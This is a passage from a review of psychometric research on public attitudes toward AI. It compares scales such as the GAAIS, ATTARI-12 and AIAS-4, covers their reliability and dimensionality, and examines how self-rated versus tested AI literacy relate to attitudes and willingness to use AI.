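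The face-judging study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, provides more direct evidence because it recorded people's decisions. The researchers showed 295 online participants 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, and asked which were which. They chose faces that 64% to 84% of people in an earlier study had classified correctly. Each face came with guidance saying that it was real or synthetic. Half the participants, chosen at random, believed that the guidance came from AI, and the rest that it came from humans. In fact, the researchers had written all of it and made half of it wrong.

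On average, participants followed 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. The supposed source made no significant difference. Participants classified 66% of the faces correctly, compared with 67% for people in the earlier study who had no guidance, so the guidance neither helped nor harmed them overall.

Self-reports were again unreliable. People who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces, while those who said they had ignored it agreed on about 44.

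The researchers then tested whether attitudes predicted performance, which they measured with d′ (d-prime). A d′ of 0 means that someone cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, and a d′ of 3 means near-perfect discrimination. They counted a "hit" when someone classified a face correctly with correct guidance, and a "false alarm" when someone classified it wrongly with incorrect guidance. Both are cases of following the guidance, so:

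d′ = z(share of correct guidance followed) − z(share of incorrect guidance followed)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The averages give z(.76) − z(.43) = .70 + .17 = .87, close to the researchers' reported mean d′ of .90. Their d′ therefore measures how well people distinguished good guidance from bad.

People with higher Negative scores, meaning fewer concerns about AI, did worse. Each additional point on the subscale went with a d′ about .15 lower (p = .004), or roughly two more mistakes in 80 faces. The effect appeared among people who believed the guidance came from AI (−.19) but was not significant among those who believed it came from humans. Positive scores did not predict d′, so only a lack of worry was linked to worse performance, although the researchers' summary links it to "more positive attitudes".

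The study's other measure, a bias score called c, does not support the conclusion that unworried people follow AI too readily. The researchers interpret its negative average as a tendency to answer "real", but by their own definitions of hits and false alarms, c measures how readily people follow guidance of any kind. The averages again fit this reading, since they give a c of −.26, close to the reported −.28. As one would expect, people who said they had ignored the guidance also had higher values of c than those who said they had always used it.

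Neither GAAIS subscale predicted response bias (c). People with few concerns about AI seem to have followed the guidance about as often as everyone else, but to have been worse at judging when to follow it. Trust in other people predicted c, so more trusting participants probably followed the guidance more often.

Participants completed the GAAIS after judging the faces, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Someone who noticed that the AI guidance was often wrong would have done better on the task and might then have reported more concern about AI. This would also explain why the link appeared only in the AI group. Giving participants the questionnaire a week or so before the task would remove the problem.

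The guidance was also right only half the time, which made it worthless. With a system that is right 95% of the time, worried people might do worse because they would reject good advice.

Other experiments have measured general views of AI alongside behaviour, but with different questionnaires. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general knowledge questions and then saw advice that they believed came from a language model. How often they took the advice correlated at .58 with their trust in the model on that task and at .41 with their general trust in it. The correlation was stronger for the task-specific measure, as the principle of compatibility would suggest, although people again gave their ratings after the task.

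Findings on personality suggest that people with favourable attitudes to AI do not necessarily rely on it. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* found that people high in openness were less likely to follow an AI system's advice, though the effect was only just significant (p = .035). In China and Japan, however, open people had more favourable attitudes to AI. A curious person might plausibly enjoy AI and still question its answers.

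The evidence in medicine has the same gap. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identifies 11 studies that measured people's attitudes before they worked with an AI system. People with negative attitudes tended to agree less with the AI's recommendations, but none of the studies tested whether attitudes affected performance.

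### How steady one person's scores are

A score can predict later behaviour only if it stays reasonably stable in the meantime. The UK averages changed little before ChatGPT. The Positive average was 3.60 in 2019, then 3.60 and 3.61 in the two 2021 studies, while the Negative average was 2.93, 3.10 and 3.14 in the same studies. But each study sampled different people, so the averages don't show how much any one person's score changes.

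Only a few studies have questioned the same people twice. The Iranian validation, with its correlations of .69 and .74 between the two sittings, gives the most direct evidence. If scores have the same spread both times, the typical change in one person's score is:

typical change = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

If scores from two testings correlate at .70 and have a standard deviation of .65, about the UK value, one person's score would typically change by .65 × √.6, or roughly half a point. About a third of people would move by more than that, up or down, even if nothing had been done to change their minds. Maria, whose Negative score was 2.38, could easily score 2.9 the next time without having become less worried in any lasting way. The average of 100 people would typically change by only about 0.05 points.

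With an alpha of .85, random error in the answers alone should typically change a score by about .36 points. The rest presumably comes from things that vary between sittings, such as mood and the news, or from real changes of opinion.

The Australian study by Vo and colleagues leaves people whose attitudes changed out of its stability figures, so it does not give a better estimate. Attitude scores can be steadier than the Iranian figures suggest. In *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, 378 Chinese postgraduates twice answered a different questionnaire, about generative AI, and their scores correlated at .86. By the same formula, a correlation that high would reduce the typical change to about .34 points on a scale with the spread of the GAAIS.

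A high correlation would still not show that attitudes had stayed the same. If everyone became 0.3 points more worried between the two sittings, the correlation would not change. Researchers also need to report the average change in a group that received no teaching or other intervention, and none of these studies provides that figure for the GAAIS.

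## Which other scales exist, and when is a general scale the wrong choice?

Researchers have many alternatives to the GAAIS. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) reviews 51 journal articles published since 2022 that develop, translate or test a scale of attitudes toward AI. Of these articles, 27 introduce a new scale. The scales have 4 to 44 statements and one to six dimensions. The most common design has two dimensions, but these are not always positive and negative attitudes. One healthcare scale, for example, separates effects on operations and the workforce from clinical benefits.

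### The main rivals

The table compares the GAAIS with four other general scales.

| Scale | Statements | Scores | Answer options | First tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20 | Positive, Negative | 5 | 99 UK workers |
| ATAI | 5 | Acceptance, Fear | 11 | 958 people in Germany, China and the UK |
| AIAS-4 | 4 | One | 10 | 230 UK and 300 US adults |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | One | 5 | 490 US adults and 166 German students |
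| AI Attitudes Inventory | 16 | Positive, Negative | 5 | 604 US adults |

*Assessing the attitude towards artificial intelligence* (Sindermann, Sha and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ATAI, a short measure in German, Chinese and English. Two of its five statements measure acceptance: trust in AI and the belief that it will benefit humankind. The other three measure fear, including the fear that AI will cause job losses and destroy humankind. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, the protocol for a trial that uses the ATAI, reports that Cronbach's alpha in the German sample was only .65 for Acceptance and .66 for Fear.

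Stein and colleagues criticise the ATAI for this low reliability. By the formula for alpha, these values imply a correlation of .48 between the two acceptance statements and an average correlation of .39 among the three fear statements, compared with an average of .38 within each GAAIS subscale. The ATAI statements are therefore at least as closely related to each other as the GAAIS ones, and reliability is low because there are too few of them for much of the random error to cancel.

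In *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) objected that the GAAIS takes too long for large surveys and that the ATAI emphasises extreme outcomes. Grassini first tested five statements on 230 UK adults. Four were favourable: that AI will improve the respondent's life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it in the future and that it is positive for humanity. The fifth, that AI is a threat to humans, correlated only weakly with the others, so Grassini dropped it. The remaining four fitted a single factor in a US sample.

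In *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2024) first tried to build a single scale. They gave 96 candidate statements to 604 US adults in January 2024, reverse-scored the 54 unfavourable ones, and used Rasch analysis to repeatedly remove the statements that fitted worst. After they had removed 82, the remaining 14 were all favourable. They then analysed the favourable and unfavourable statements separately and kept eight of each. The two subscales had alphas of .93 and .91 but correlated at only .29, less than the two GAAIS subscales did in the UK.

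Both attempts to build a single scale dropped worries about AI. A researcher who chooses the AIAS-4 for its brevity will therefore learn about people's hopes and intentions but little about their fears.

### Scales borrowed from robots

Questionnaires about robots are older than those about AI, and several teams have adapted them by replacing the word "robot" with "AI". Krägeloh and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Persson, Laaksoharju and Koga reworded all 14 statements of the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale to refer to AI. Respondents' answers formed three factors, covering concrete uses of AI, hypothetical uses, and emotions and relationships with AI. There was no factor for favourable attitudes, because the original scale measures only negative ones.

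Some statements about robots can't be adapted to generative AI. In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) had to drop the one about feeling nervous just standing in front of a robot.

Krägeloh and colleagues also took 44 of their 96 candidate statements from robot questionnaires. The final scale includes only one of these among its eight positive statements, but four among its eight negative ones. People seem to have similar fears about robots and AI, such as losing contact with other humans, but different hopes for each.

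### How closely the scales agree

When the same people in Spain answered the GAAIS and the ATAI, the two measures of worry correlated at .80 and the two measures of enthusiasm at .66. Juranek and Pochwatko gave the ATTARI-12 and the AIAS-4 to 332 people in Poland and found a correlation of .85. They also gave participants questionnaires about robots, anxiety about AI and the belief that human nature is unique.

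| Correlation with | ATTARI-12 | AIAS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | −.72 | −.60 |
| Anxiety about AI | −.69 | −.55 |
| Negative attitude to robots with human traits | −.56 | −.46 |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −.27 | −.23 |

The AIAS-4's correlations with the other questionnaires are all about a fifth weaker than the ATTARI-12's. The AIAS-4 has only four statements, so it contains more random error, but this cannot explain the whole difference. Error alone would weaken the correlations this much only if the AIAS-4's reliability were about .63. It could then correlate with the ATTARI-12, whose reliability is .94, at no more than about .77, but the observed correlation is .85. The rest of the difference probably arises because half the ATTARI-12 statements are unfavourable to AI and none of the AIAS-4 statements are. The ATTARI-12 may therefore capture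 more worry, or its unfavourable statements may share a wording effect with the other questionnaires, whose statements are mostly unfavourable.

Attitudes toward AI and robots overlap a good deal. Among 490 Americans, Stein and colleagues found a correlation of .68 between the ATTARI-12 and a three-item measure of attitudes toward robots. Correcting for random error raises it to about .80.

Surveys with room for only two questions can instead ask one about positive attitudes toward AI and one about negative attitudes. In *Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items*, samples of 151 and 386 German speakers answered these two questions as well as the GAAIS and the ATAI. The single questions correlated moderately to strongly with both scales.

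Olpak calls for more direct comparisons between competing scales. Comparing the GAAIS with the ATTARI-12 would be the most useful, because their designers disagree about whether attitudes toward AI have one dimension or two.

### One score or two?

Stein and colleagues measure attitudes on one dimension because they see hopes and fears as its opposite ends. They wrote 24 statements and kept 12, divided equally among thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour. They regard these as different expressions of one attitude, so they do not score them separately.

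A single factor did not fit the first sample well (CFI = .85). Adding a second factor for the six unfavourable statements made the fit good (.98). The general factor accounted for 79% of the variance that the two factors explained, which was taken as evidence that the scale essentially measures one attitude. The Polish version gave similar results, with a CFI of .84 for a single factor.

The general factor's 79% share of the explained variance makes the scale look more one-dimensional than it is. The model includes a wording factor only for the unfavourable statements, so it attributes everything the favourable statements share to the general factor. Among the unfavourable statements, the published loadings imply that the general factor accounts for about 58% of the explained variance and the wording factor for 42%. This is equivalent to a correlation of about .76 between a favourable and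 an unfavourable factor, compared with .49 and .57 for the GAAIS in its two UK studies.

The closer link is to be expected, because the ATTARI-12's favourable and unfavourable statements cover the same topics, unlike those of the GAAIS. Differences between the US and UK samples may also contribute.

A single score works well when researchers want to know whether people who generally favour AI behave differently from those who don't. In June 2026, *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,201 people in Germany whether they would join a survey panel in which AI models supply some of the answers. Those likely to join averaged 3.63 on the ATTARI-12, compared with 3.13 for those unlikely to join. One score was enough because the researchers wanted to know whether recruitment would leave out people who dislike AI.

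Separate positive and negative scores are better than a single total when groups might differ in their hopes about AI but not in their worries. In the sample of Krägeloh and colleagues, people with no more than a high-school education averaged 20.49 on the positive subscale, which runs from 8 to 40, compared with 22.76 for people with an undergraduate degree and 26.12 for those with a postgraduate degree. Negative scores did not differ by education. A single total would have given the impression that better-educated people also worried less.

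The ATTARI-12 may also be better for tracking individuals over time. Stein and colleagues questioned 150 German students twice, about a month apart, and scores on the two occasions correlated at .80. Given the scores' standard deviation of .64, a student's score would typically change by about 0.4 points, slightly less than the half point estimated for the GAAIS from the Iranian data. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller change to the scale itself.

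### Is "AI" too vague a thing to ask about?

Sikorski and colleagues argue that GAAIS and ATAI statements are too general for studying generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In their view, these scales mainly reflect older systems that classify, predict or automate decisions. The scales also hardly cover the questions generative AI raises about creative work, copyright and having an AI system as a colleague.

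They developed a four-item scale called AGAWA, which measures attitudes toward generative AI as a workplace associate. In early 2025, 296 Polish students rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The researchers kept four:

- Companies that use generative AI will gain an advantage over those that do not.
- Companies should use it as extensively as the law allows.
- It will support the respondent's professional work.
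- Using it at work does not raise a moral objection for the respondent.

AGAWA had an alpha of .80. Its scores correlated at .57 with how often students said they used generative AI, while the GAAIS Positive subscale correlated at .31 with weekly use of generative AI in Japan. The principle of compatibility predicts this difference, because AGAWA and the question about use concern the same technology. The comparison is rough, however, because one sample consisted of students and the other had an average age of 52.

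The evidence for AGAWA's structure is weaker than its published fit values suggest. Those values imply 18 degrees of freedom, but a one-factor model of four statements has two, so they must come from a larger model. The scale also has no statement about losing work to AI. The students' answers to two statements, about their jobs and about AI replacing knowledge workers, did not group with the other four. Worries about jobs did not fit the GAAIS either.

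Sikorski and colleagues are right that a general scale is a poor tool for deciding how to introduce a chatbot in an office. General attitudes still matter because voters and politicians discuss AI as a whole, and laws such as the EU's AI Act apply to many kinds of system at once. Stein and colleagues also expect a general attitude to influence how people respond to technologies that do not yet exist, which no specific scale can cover.

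Some data support this expectation. ATTARI-12 scores correlated at .60 with attitudes toward voice assistants in the US sample and at .64 with interest in a career involving AI among the German students. Each sample answered both sets of questions in a single survey, so these correlations do not show whether general attitudes predict later behavior.

Respondents may have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI. Researchers usually try to prevent this with an introduction, but their introductions differ. Schepman and Rodway's broad definition could include robots, whereas Grassini described virtual assistants, media recommendations, grammar checkers and chatbots. Researchers could measure how much the wording affects answers by randomly assigning people to read one of these introductions before they complete the same scale.

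Scales for narrower subjects avoid much of this ambiguity. Gnambs (2025) describes a version of the ATTARI-12 for work, healthcare and education. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* adapts a five-item questionnaire that has the ATAI's two dimensions but asks about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Results from such scales are more useful to people who run a hospital or a school, but harder to compare with each other.

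### Attitudes before and after the generative AI boom

A scale can also become outdated if the technology changes. Schepman and Rodway developed their scale before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as did Sindermann and colleagues. Grassini suggested that attitudes might have changed significantly since then.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, tested this in Switzerland. They surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and a different sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. The company that ran the surveys set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents read about seven kinds of decision:

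- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision, and said how much control humans should have.

| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
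|---|---|---|
| AI decision not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI decision definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI can decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Average acceptance, estimated from the full distribution of answers, fell from about 2.77 to 2.60 on the five-point scale, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. The change is small, but strong opposition grew noticeably. Most people in both surveys wanted humans and AI to share the decision in some way, although the proportion fell from 72% to 67%. By 2023, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and about 45% had tried it.

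The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the decline, because other things happened during those 17 months and there was no comparison group. It also cannot show who changed their minds, because the two samples contained different people. The survey measures acceptance of AI in particular decisions, most of them with serious consequences. If a person became more enthusiastic about AI for writing emails and more opposed to AI in prisons, their GAAIS Positive score might rise while their acceptance, as measured by the Swiss survey, fell.

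The survey's introduction was the same in 2022 and 2023, which makes the two years easier to compare. It named examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and told people not to think of machines that surpass human intelligence, such as HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. Even so, some people in 2023 may have pictured a chatbot deciding on a prisoner's release, which few would have done in 2022.

### Do the statements still mean the same thing?

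In 2019, people who agreed that AI systems can perform better than humans were partly making a prediction, because most had only seen AI do things like win at chess or recommend films. By 2026, AI does better than most people at many everyday intellectual tasks, and anyone with a phone can check this. Someone who dislikes AI can now agree with the statement as readily as someone who likes it.

This could raise the average answer to a statement among people whose attitudes have not changed. It could also lower the statement's loading, because the statement would no longer separate enthusiasts from sceptics. If answers to two of the 12 positive statements rose by 0.6 points each for this reason, the Positive score would rise by 0.1. With 1,000 respondents in each year, that increase would be statistically significant, and researchers might report that the public had become more positive about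 AI.

Other scales also have items that become dated. In early 2023, people could reasonably agree or disagree with the AIAS-4 statement about using AI in the future, but someone who uses a chatbot every day can hardly disagree with it. Statements about feelings, such as the ATTARI-12's "I have strong negative emotions about AI", probably age better because no new product can make them true or false for everyone.

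If people dislike chatbots more than they disliked the AI of 2019, their attitude toward AI has changed, and a general scale should reflect that change. The scale is misleading only if a statement's meaning has changed, so that people with the same attitude now answer it differently.

Researchers can test for this with the methods they use to compare countries, treating each year as a group. Measurement invariance tests would show whether the loadings and intercepts are the same in both years. Rasch analysis can check whether people from different groups who have the same overall attitude answer a statement differently. Krägeloh and colleagues used it to find and remove a positive statement that worked differently across age groups. With 500 people in each year, a shift of 0.3 points in one statement would be easy to detect.

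Schepman and Rodway already have UK answers from 2021, 2022 and 2024 to the statements in the Short GAAIS-10. Comparing them would cover the first two years of ChatGPT, although the 2024 sample is more representative than the earlier ones. A new UK sample that answered all 20 statements would extend the comparison to the present.

Neither method can detect a shift that affects every statement equally, because it would look like a change in attitude. To find such a shift, researchers would have to ask people in interviews what they were thinking of when they answered, or question the same people repeatedly, as Vo and colleagues did in Australia.

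### Choosing a scale

The choice depends mainly on what researchers want to explain and how many questions they can ask.

| Purpose | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether hopes and worries differ or have different causes | GAAIS or AI Attitudes Inventory, with both scores reported |
| Comparing people who generally like AI with people who don't | ATTARI-12 |
| Adding a few questions to a long survey | AIAS-4 if worries don't matter, ATAI if they do |
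| Predicting the use of one kind of AI | A scale for that technology or workplace |
| Tracking opinion over several years | The scale used in the first year, unchanged |

Researchers who choose a specific scale should consider adding a short general one to compare their sample with others. They should also publish the introduction that respondents read, because it is part of the question. In a study that follows people over time, the answer format must stay the same. For example, the ATAI's original format runs from 0 to 10, but *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* describes a study that used five options, so averages from the two formats are not comparable.

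If the survey is not in English, a good translation may matter more than the scale's design. A new scale is worth developing only when no existing one covers the subject. Olpak agrees and would rather researchers test existing scales.

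## Do people who know more about AI like it more?

People who say they know a lot about AI usually like it more than others do, but people who do well on tests of AI knowledge are often less keen to use it. Both findings can be true because people's ratings of their own knowledge have very little to do with their test scores.

### Self-ratings and tests

Most measures of AI literacy are questionnaires in which people rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that a 2024 systematic review found 13 such scales and only three tests.

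Surveys that use the GAAIS often pair it with Wang and colleagues' AI Literacy Scale (AILS). It has 12 statements, three each about noticing AI, using it, evaluating it and behaving ethically with it. One, quoted in *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)*, is "I can distinguish between intelligent devices and non-intelligent devices". People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse-score three statements and add up the answers, so totals run from 12 to 84.

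The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) is a test with right and wrong answers. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online AI courses, cut them to 107 and gave those to 514 people in Germany. The final version has 51 multiple-choice questions on understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, as well as ethics and generative AI.

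Self-ratings and tests of AI literacy measure different things. Scores on AICOS, a knowledge test, correlated at .58 with another knowledge test but at only .04 with self-rated literacy. Random error cannot explain the second figure. AICOS has a reliability of .83, and even if the self-ratings had a reliability of only .70, correcting for error would raise the correlation to only about .05.

Verí pooled this result with two others and estimated an average correlation of .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.05 to .16. All three studies came from the same research programme and used versions of one self-rating questionnaire, so the evidence behind the estimate is narrow. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, compared several parts of a self-rating scale with a test among 288 teachers and found correlations from .07 to .24, which are higher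 but still weak.

Self-ratings can be wrong for several reasons. People need some knowledge of a subject to notice what they don't understand about it. They also compare themselves with those around them, so a nurse who uses a chatbot every day may choose 6 out of 7 while a software engineer who works with specialists chooses 4. Markus and colleagues cite earlier research that describes subjective knowledge as a "feeling of knowing". People who enjoy AI may have more of that feeling, which would link self-rated literacy to attitude even if they knew no more than others.

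Tests also have limits, because a person can know how a language model works and still accept its mistakes, and questions about a fast-moving technology go out of date. But they seem to measure something useful. In a study Verí describes, scores on a 20-question test of generative AI were a better predictor of people's performance on tasks with an AI system than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT.

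### Surveys that use self-ratings

In Zeng and colleagues' survey of Chinese nurses, AI literacy, measured with the AILS, correlated at .549 with the GAAIS total after adjustment for education, workplace and other characteristics. Because the two subscales were almost unrelated among these nurses, that figure could reflect a correlation of about .7 with the Positive subscale and none with the Negative, or about .4 with each.

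*AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* also combines the AILS and the GAAIS, with 1,031 nurses and interns in China. The researchers drew a network of all 32 statements instead of correlating subscale scores. A line between two statements means that answers to them are correlated after controlling for the other 30. The statements with the strongest links to other parts of the network were all about literacy, led by one about using AI to work more efficiently. That statement is close in meaning to the GAAIS statements about wanting to use AI, so some of the link between literacy and attitude may come from asking similar questions twice.

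The researchers conclude that fear of AI dominates the nurses' thinking, because the statement that AI is sinister had the greatest total strength of links. But that total includes links to other negative statements, and the Negative subscale had an alpha of .96 in their pilot study, so the statement may be central mainly because it resembles the other negative ones.

Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024), in *Meta AI literacy scale*, used a different self-rating questionnaire, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, and gave separate figures for positive and negative attitudes. The negative-attitude scores in the table are not reversed, so a minus sign means that people who rated their skill higher had less negative attitudes.

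| Self-rated skill | Positive attitude | Negative attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Overall literacy | .55 | −.13 (not significant) |
| Using AI | .56 | −.17 |
| Understanding AI | .55 | −.11 (not significant) |
| AI ethics | .45 | −.08 (not significant) |
| Recognizing AI | .27 | −.05 (not significant) |

People with higher AI literacy tended to have more positive attitudes toward AI, but literacy was barely related to negative attitudes. Literacy accounted for 30% of the variation in positive attitudes (a correlation of .55) and less than 2% of the variation in negative attitudes.

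*AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* (Satmaz and Adıyaman, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 335 trainee teachers in Türkiye. The trainees completed the AILS, along with a questionnaire about AI anxiety and a two-part attitude scale other than the GAAIS. Those with higher self-rated literacy had more positive attitudes. Literacy was linked to negative attitudes through anxiety, since more literate trainees were slightly less anxious (a standardized coefficient of −.17) and less anxious trainees had less negative attitudes. Anxiety about AI and negative attitudes toward it are hard to tell apart, so the anxiety score may partly measure the same worries as the negative attitude score.

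Higher AI literacy sometimes predicts less worry. Akhmadieva, Sakhieva and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between university students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, found that students with higher literacy had more positive and less negative attitudes. The link between literacy and positive attitudes is more consistent.

### Tested knowledge and willingness to use AI

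Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested what people knew about AI and found the opposite link. People who knew less tended to be more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or have it used around them.

In a poll of 301 online participants, 64% predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% predicted that they would want to use it less. The researchers also asked 36 senior managers at a European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

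The researchers then ran seven studies. They wrote a 25-question test and had two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT, draft a 17-question one. One question in the second test is which of four things is not powered by AI (the answer is a basic calculator). The correlations below follow from the published regression results.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
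| 1 | 27 countries | Share of people agreeing with four statements about AI products | −.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Intention to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online participants | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in six months | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The four statements from Study 1 | −.07 |
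| 6 | 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a survey panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Depends on the task |

Study 1 has the largest correlation but is the weakest evidence about individuals. It measured literacy with an index of each country's AI talent, based on data such as AI job titles, programming activity and online courses. That index describes a country's specialists better than its general public. Countries with more AI talent also tend to be richer. Adjusting for a United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy cut the estimated effect by 40%, although it remained significant.

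Study 3 tests another explanation for the negative link between AI literacy and use, that people with low AI literacy like new technology more or know less in general. People with higher AI literacy were in fact more willing to adopt new technology, and they did better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of .51). The negative link remained after the researchers adjusted for both factors, gender, and desire for independence.

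The link is moderate. In Study 4, each additional correct answer was associated with a preference for AI about 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone who answered five more questions correctly would be about half a point less inclined to choose AI over a human.

### Why AI might seem magical

Tully and colleagues explain the link by comparing AI to a magic trick. When an AI system predicts how funny a joke is, someone who knows little about AI may assume it has a sense of humour and be amazed. Someone who knows more sees pattern matching and is less impressed. The amazement makes people want to use AI.

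To test this, the researchers asked participants in Study 4 whether AI seems magical, with questions such as whether it seems like wizardry or has an air of mystique. People with lower test scores agreed more, and those who agreed more were more receptive to AI. Seeing AI as magical accounted for between about a tenth and a third of the link between literacy and receptivity. Study 5 added questions about awe. Lower literacy was associated with seeing AI as more magical, which was associated with more awe and, in turn, greater receptivity.

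If this explanation is right, the link should be weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Study 6 supported this across 26 tasks. The gap between people with high and low literacy was smaller when a task seemed to depend on logic or calculation rather than feelings or intuition.

Study 7 tested the prediction more directly by randomly assigning people to one of two lists of tasks covering the same ten fields, including news, healthcare and cooking. One list contained tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece or counselling dying patients. The other contained tasks that don't seem to, such as checking facts or analysing medical test results. Each additional correct answer was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower for the first list and 0.08 points higher for the second. So more knowledgeable people were more willing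 than others to give AI the tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

An experiment that tried to change how magical AI seemed gave a less clear result. The researchers described AI-generated music to 1,032 people as either enchanting and magical or practical and efficient, then asked whether they would use AI to write a birthday song. AI literacy correlated with willingness at −.12 after the magical description and −.06 after the practical one. The difference was in the expected direction but could easily have arisen by chance (p = .38).

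### What less knowledgeable people think of AI

People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI even though they did not think better of it. In Study 5, they rated it as less capable at tasks such as driving a car and composing a song, and they were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. In two smaller follow-up surveys of about 200 people each, they considered it less ethical to use AI for the 26 tasks in Study 6 and did not rate it as more capable.

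The fear questions resemble the negative statements in the GAAIS. Two of the four general statements in Study 5, that AI products make life easier and that they have more benefits than drawbacks, resemble the positive ones. If the same people had completed the GAAIS, those with higher test scores might have had slightly lower Positive scores and slightly higher Negative scores, which indicate fewer concerns.

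### Which explanation fits the conflicting results?

One explanation is that the surveys and the tests measure different kinds of literacy. A meta-analysis shows how much this can matter, although its outcome is self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can do something, and not attitude. Wan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy*, combined 36 studies of 25,251 university students. The average correlation between literacy and self-efficacy was about .50, but it varied with the measure of literacy:

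| Measure of literacy | Studies | Correlation with self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating scales that the researchers built or combined themselves | 3 | .71 |
| Established literacy scales | 21 | .52 |
| Indirect measures, such as exposure to AI | 11 | .51 |
| Knowledge test | 1 | .14 |

The established scales, which are mostly self-ratings, explain about 27% of the differences in self-efficacy, compared with 2% for the test. A high correlation is expected because rating one's AI skill is similar to rating one's confidence. The figures in the top and bottom rows are less certain. Only one study used a test, and the estimate of .71 has the same value and confidence interval as the estimate for the three studies of creative self-efficacy. Both estimates may come from the same three studies, in which case the high figure could be due to the outcome they measured.

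The link between tested knowledge of AI and less favourable views also appears outside the two tests by Tully and colleagues. Verí describes a 26-question test that researchers gave to 800 adults in Israel. People who knew more about AI's effects on society, or about how to judge knowledge claims, trusted generative AI less.

The studies also measure different outcomes, and liking AI is not the same as wanting to use it. Someone may think AI is capable and ethical but still want a human to plan a wedding. This difference probably explains part of the conflict between the findings. Tully and colleagues found a correlation of −.32 when they asked people to choose between AI and a human, but only −.07 when they used general statements closer to those of an attitude scale.

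Differences in the outcomes measured cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because surveys of self-rated literacy have also asked about willingness to use AI. Zeng and colleagues found that nurses' willingness to use AI in their work and studies correlated at .37 with self-rated literacy. In Study 3, tested literacy correlated at −.28 with reported use. The correlations had opposite signs even though both outcomes concerned use, but the nurses in China and the online participants also differed in many other ways.

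The third explanation is a shared answering style. Most AILS statements are favourable to the respondent, and the GAAIS Positive statements are favourable to AI. A habit of agreeing with statements would raise both self-rated literacy and Positive scores, and it would lower Negative scores. Literacy would then look more closely related to enthusiasm than it is, and less closely related to a lack of worry.

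The habit would have to be strong to explain the whole gap between the correlations Koch and colleagues found, .55 for hopes and .13 for freedom from worry. If literacy were equally related to both, and the habit raised one correlation and lowered the other by the same amount, the true correlation would be .34 and the shift .21 in each direction. To produce that shift, the habit would have to account for about a fifth of the differences between people on every score. That is a lot, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

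The habit of agreeing with statements also has little effect on a GAAIS total, because its effects on the two subscales mostly cancel out. It is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation of .549 among Chinese nurses on its own. Zeng and colleagues checked for shared method effects by testing whether a single factor dominated the answers, and it accounted for only 21% of the variance. This is a weak check, because a response style that added .1 or .2 to a correlation would pass it. The nurses might also have wanted to appear modern and competent. Their managers passed the questionnaire on to them, although the answers were anonymous.

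Careless answering could also distort the test results. Someone who clicks at random gets a low test score and gives, on average, a neutral answer to the question about AI and humans. If careful respondents mostly prefer humans, the random clickers will seem both ignorant and unusually open to AI. In Study 2, 42% of students failed an attention check, but the result held when the researchers excluded them. The later studies also screened people more strictly, so careless answering is probably not the main cause, though simple checks don't catch everyone.

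Of the three explanations, the difference between self-rated and tested literacy has the most support, and it accounts for the change of direction. A difference in outcomes or a habit of agreeing does not easily explain that change, though both probably affect how large the links are.

### Why these studies cannot show that knowledge changes attitudes

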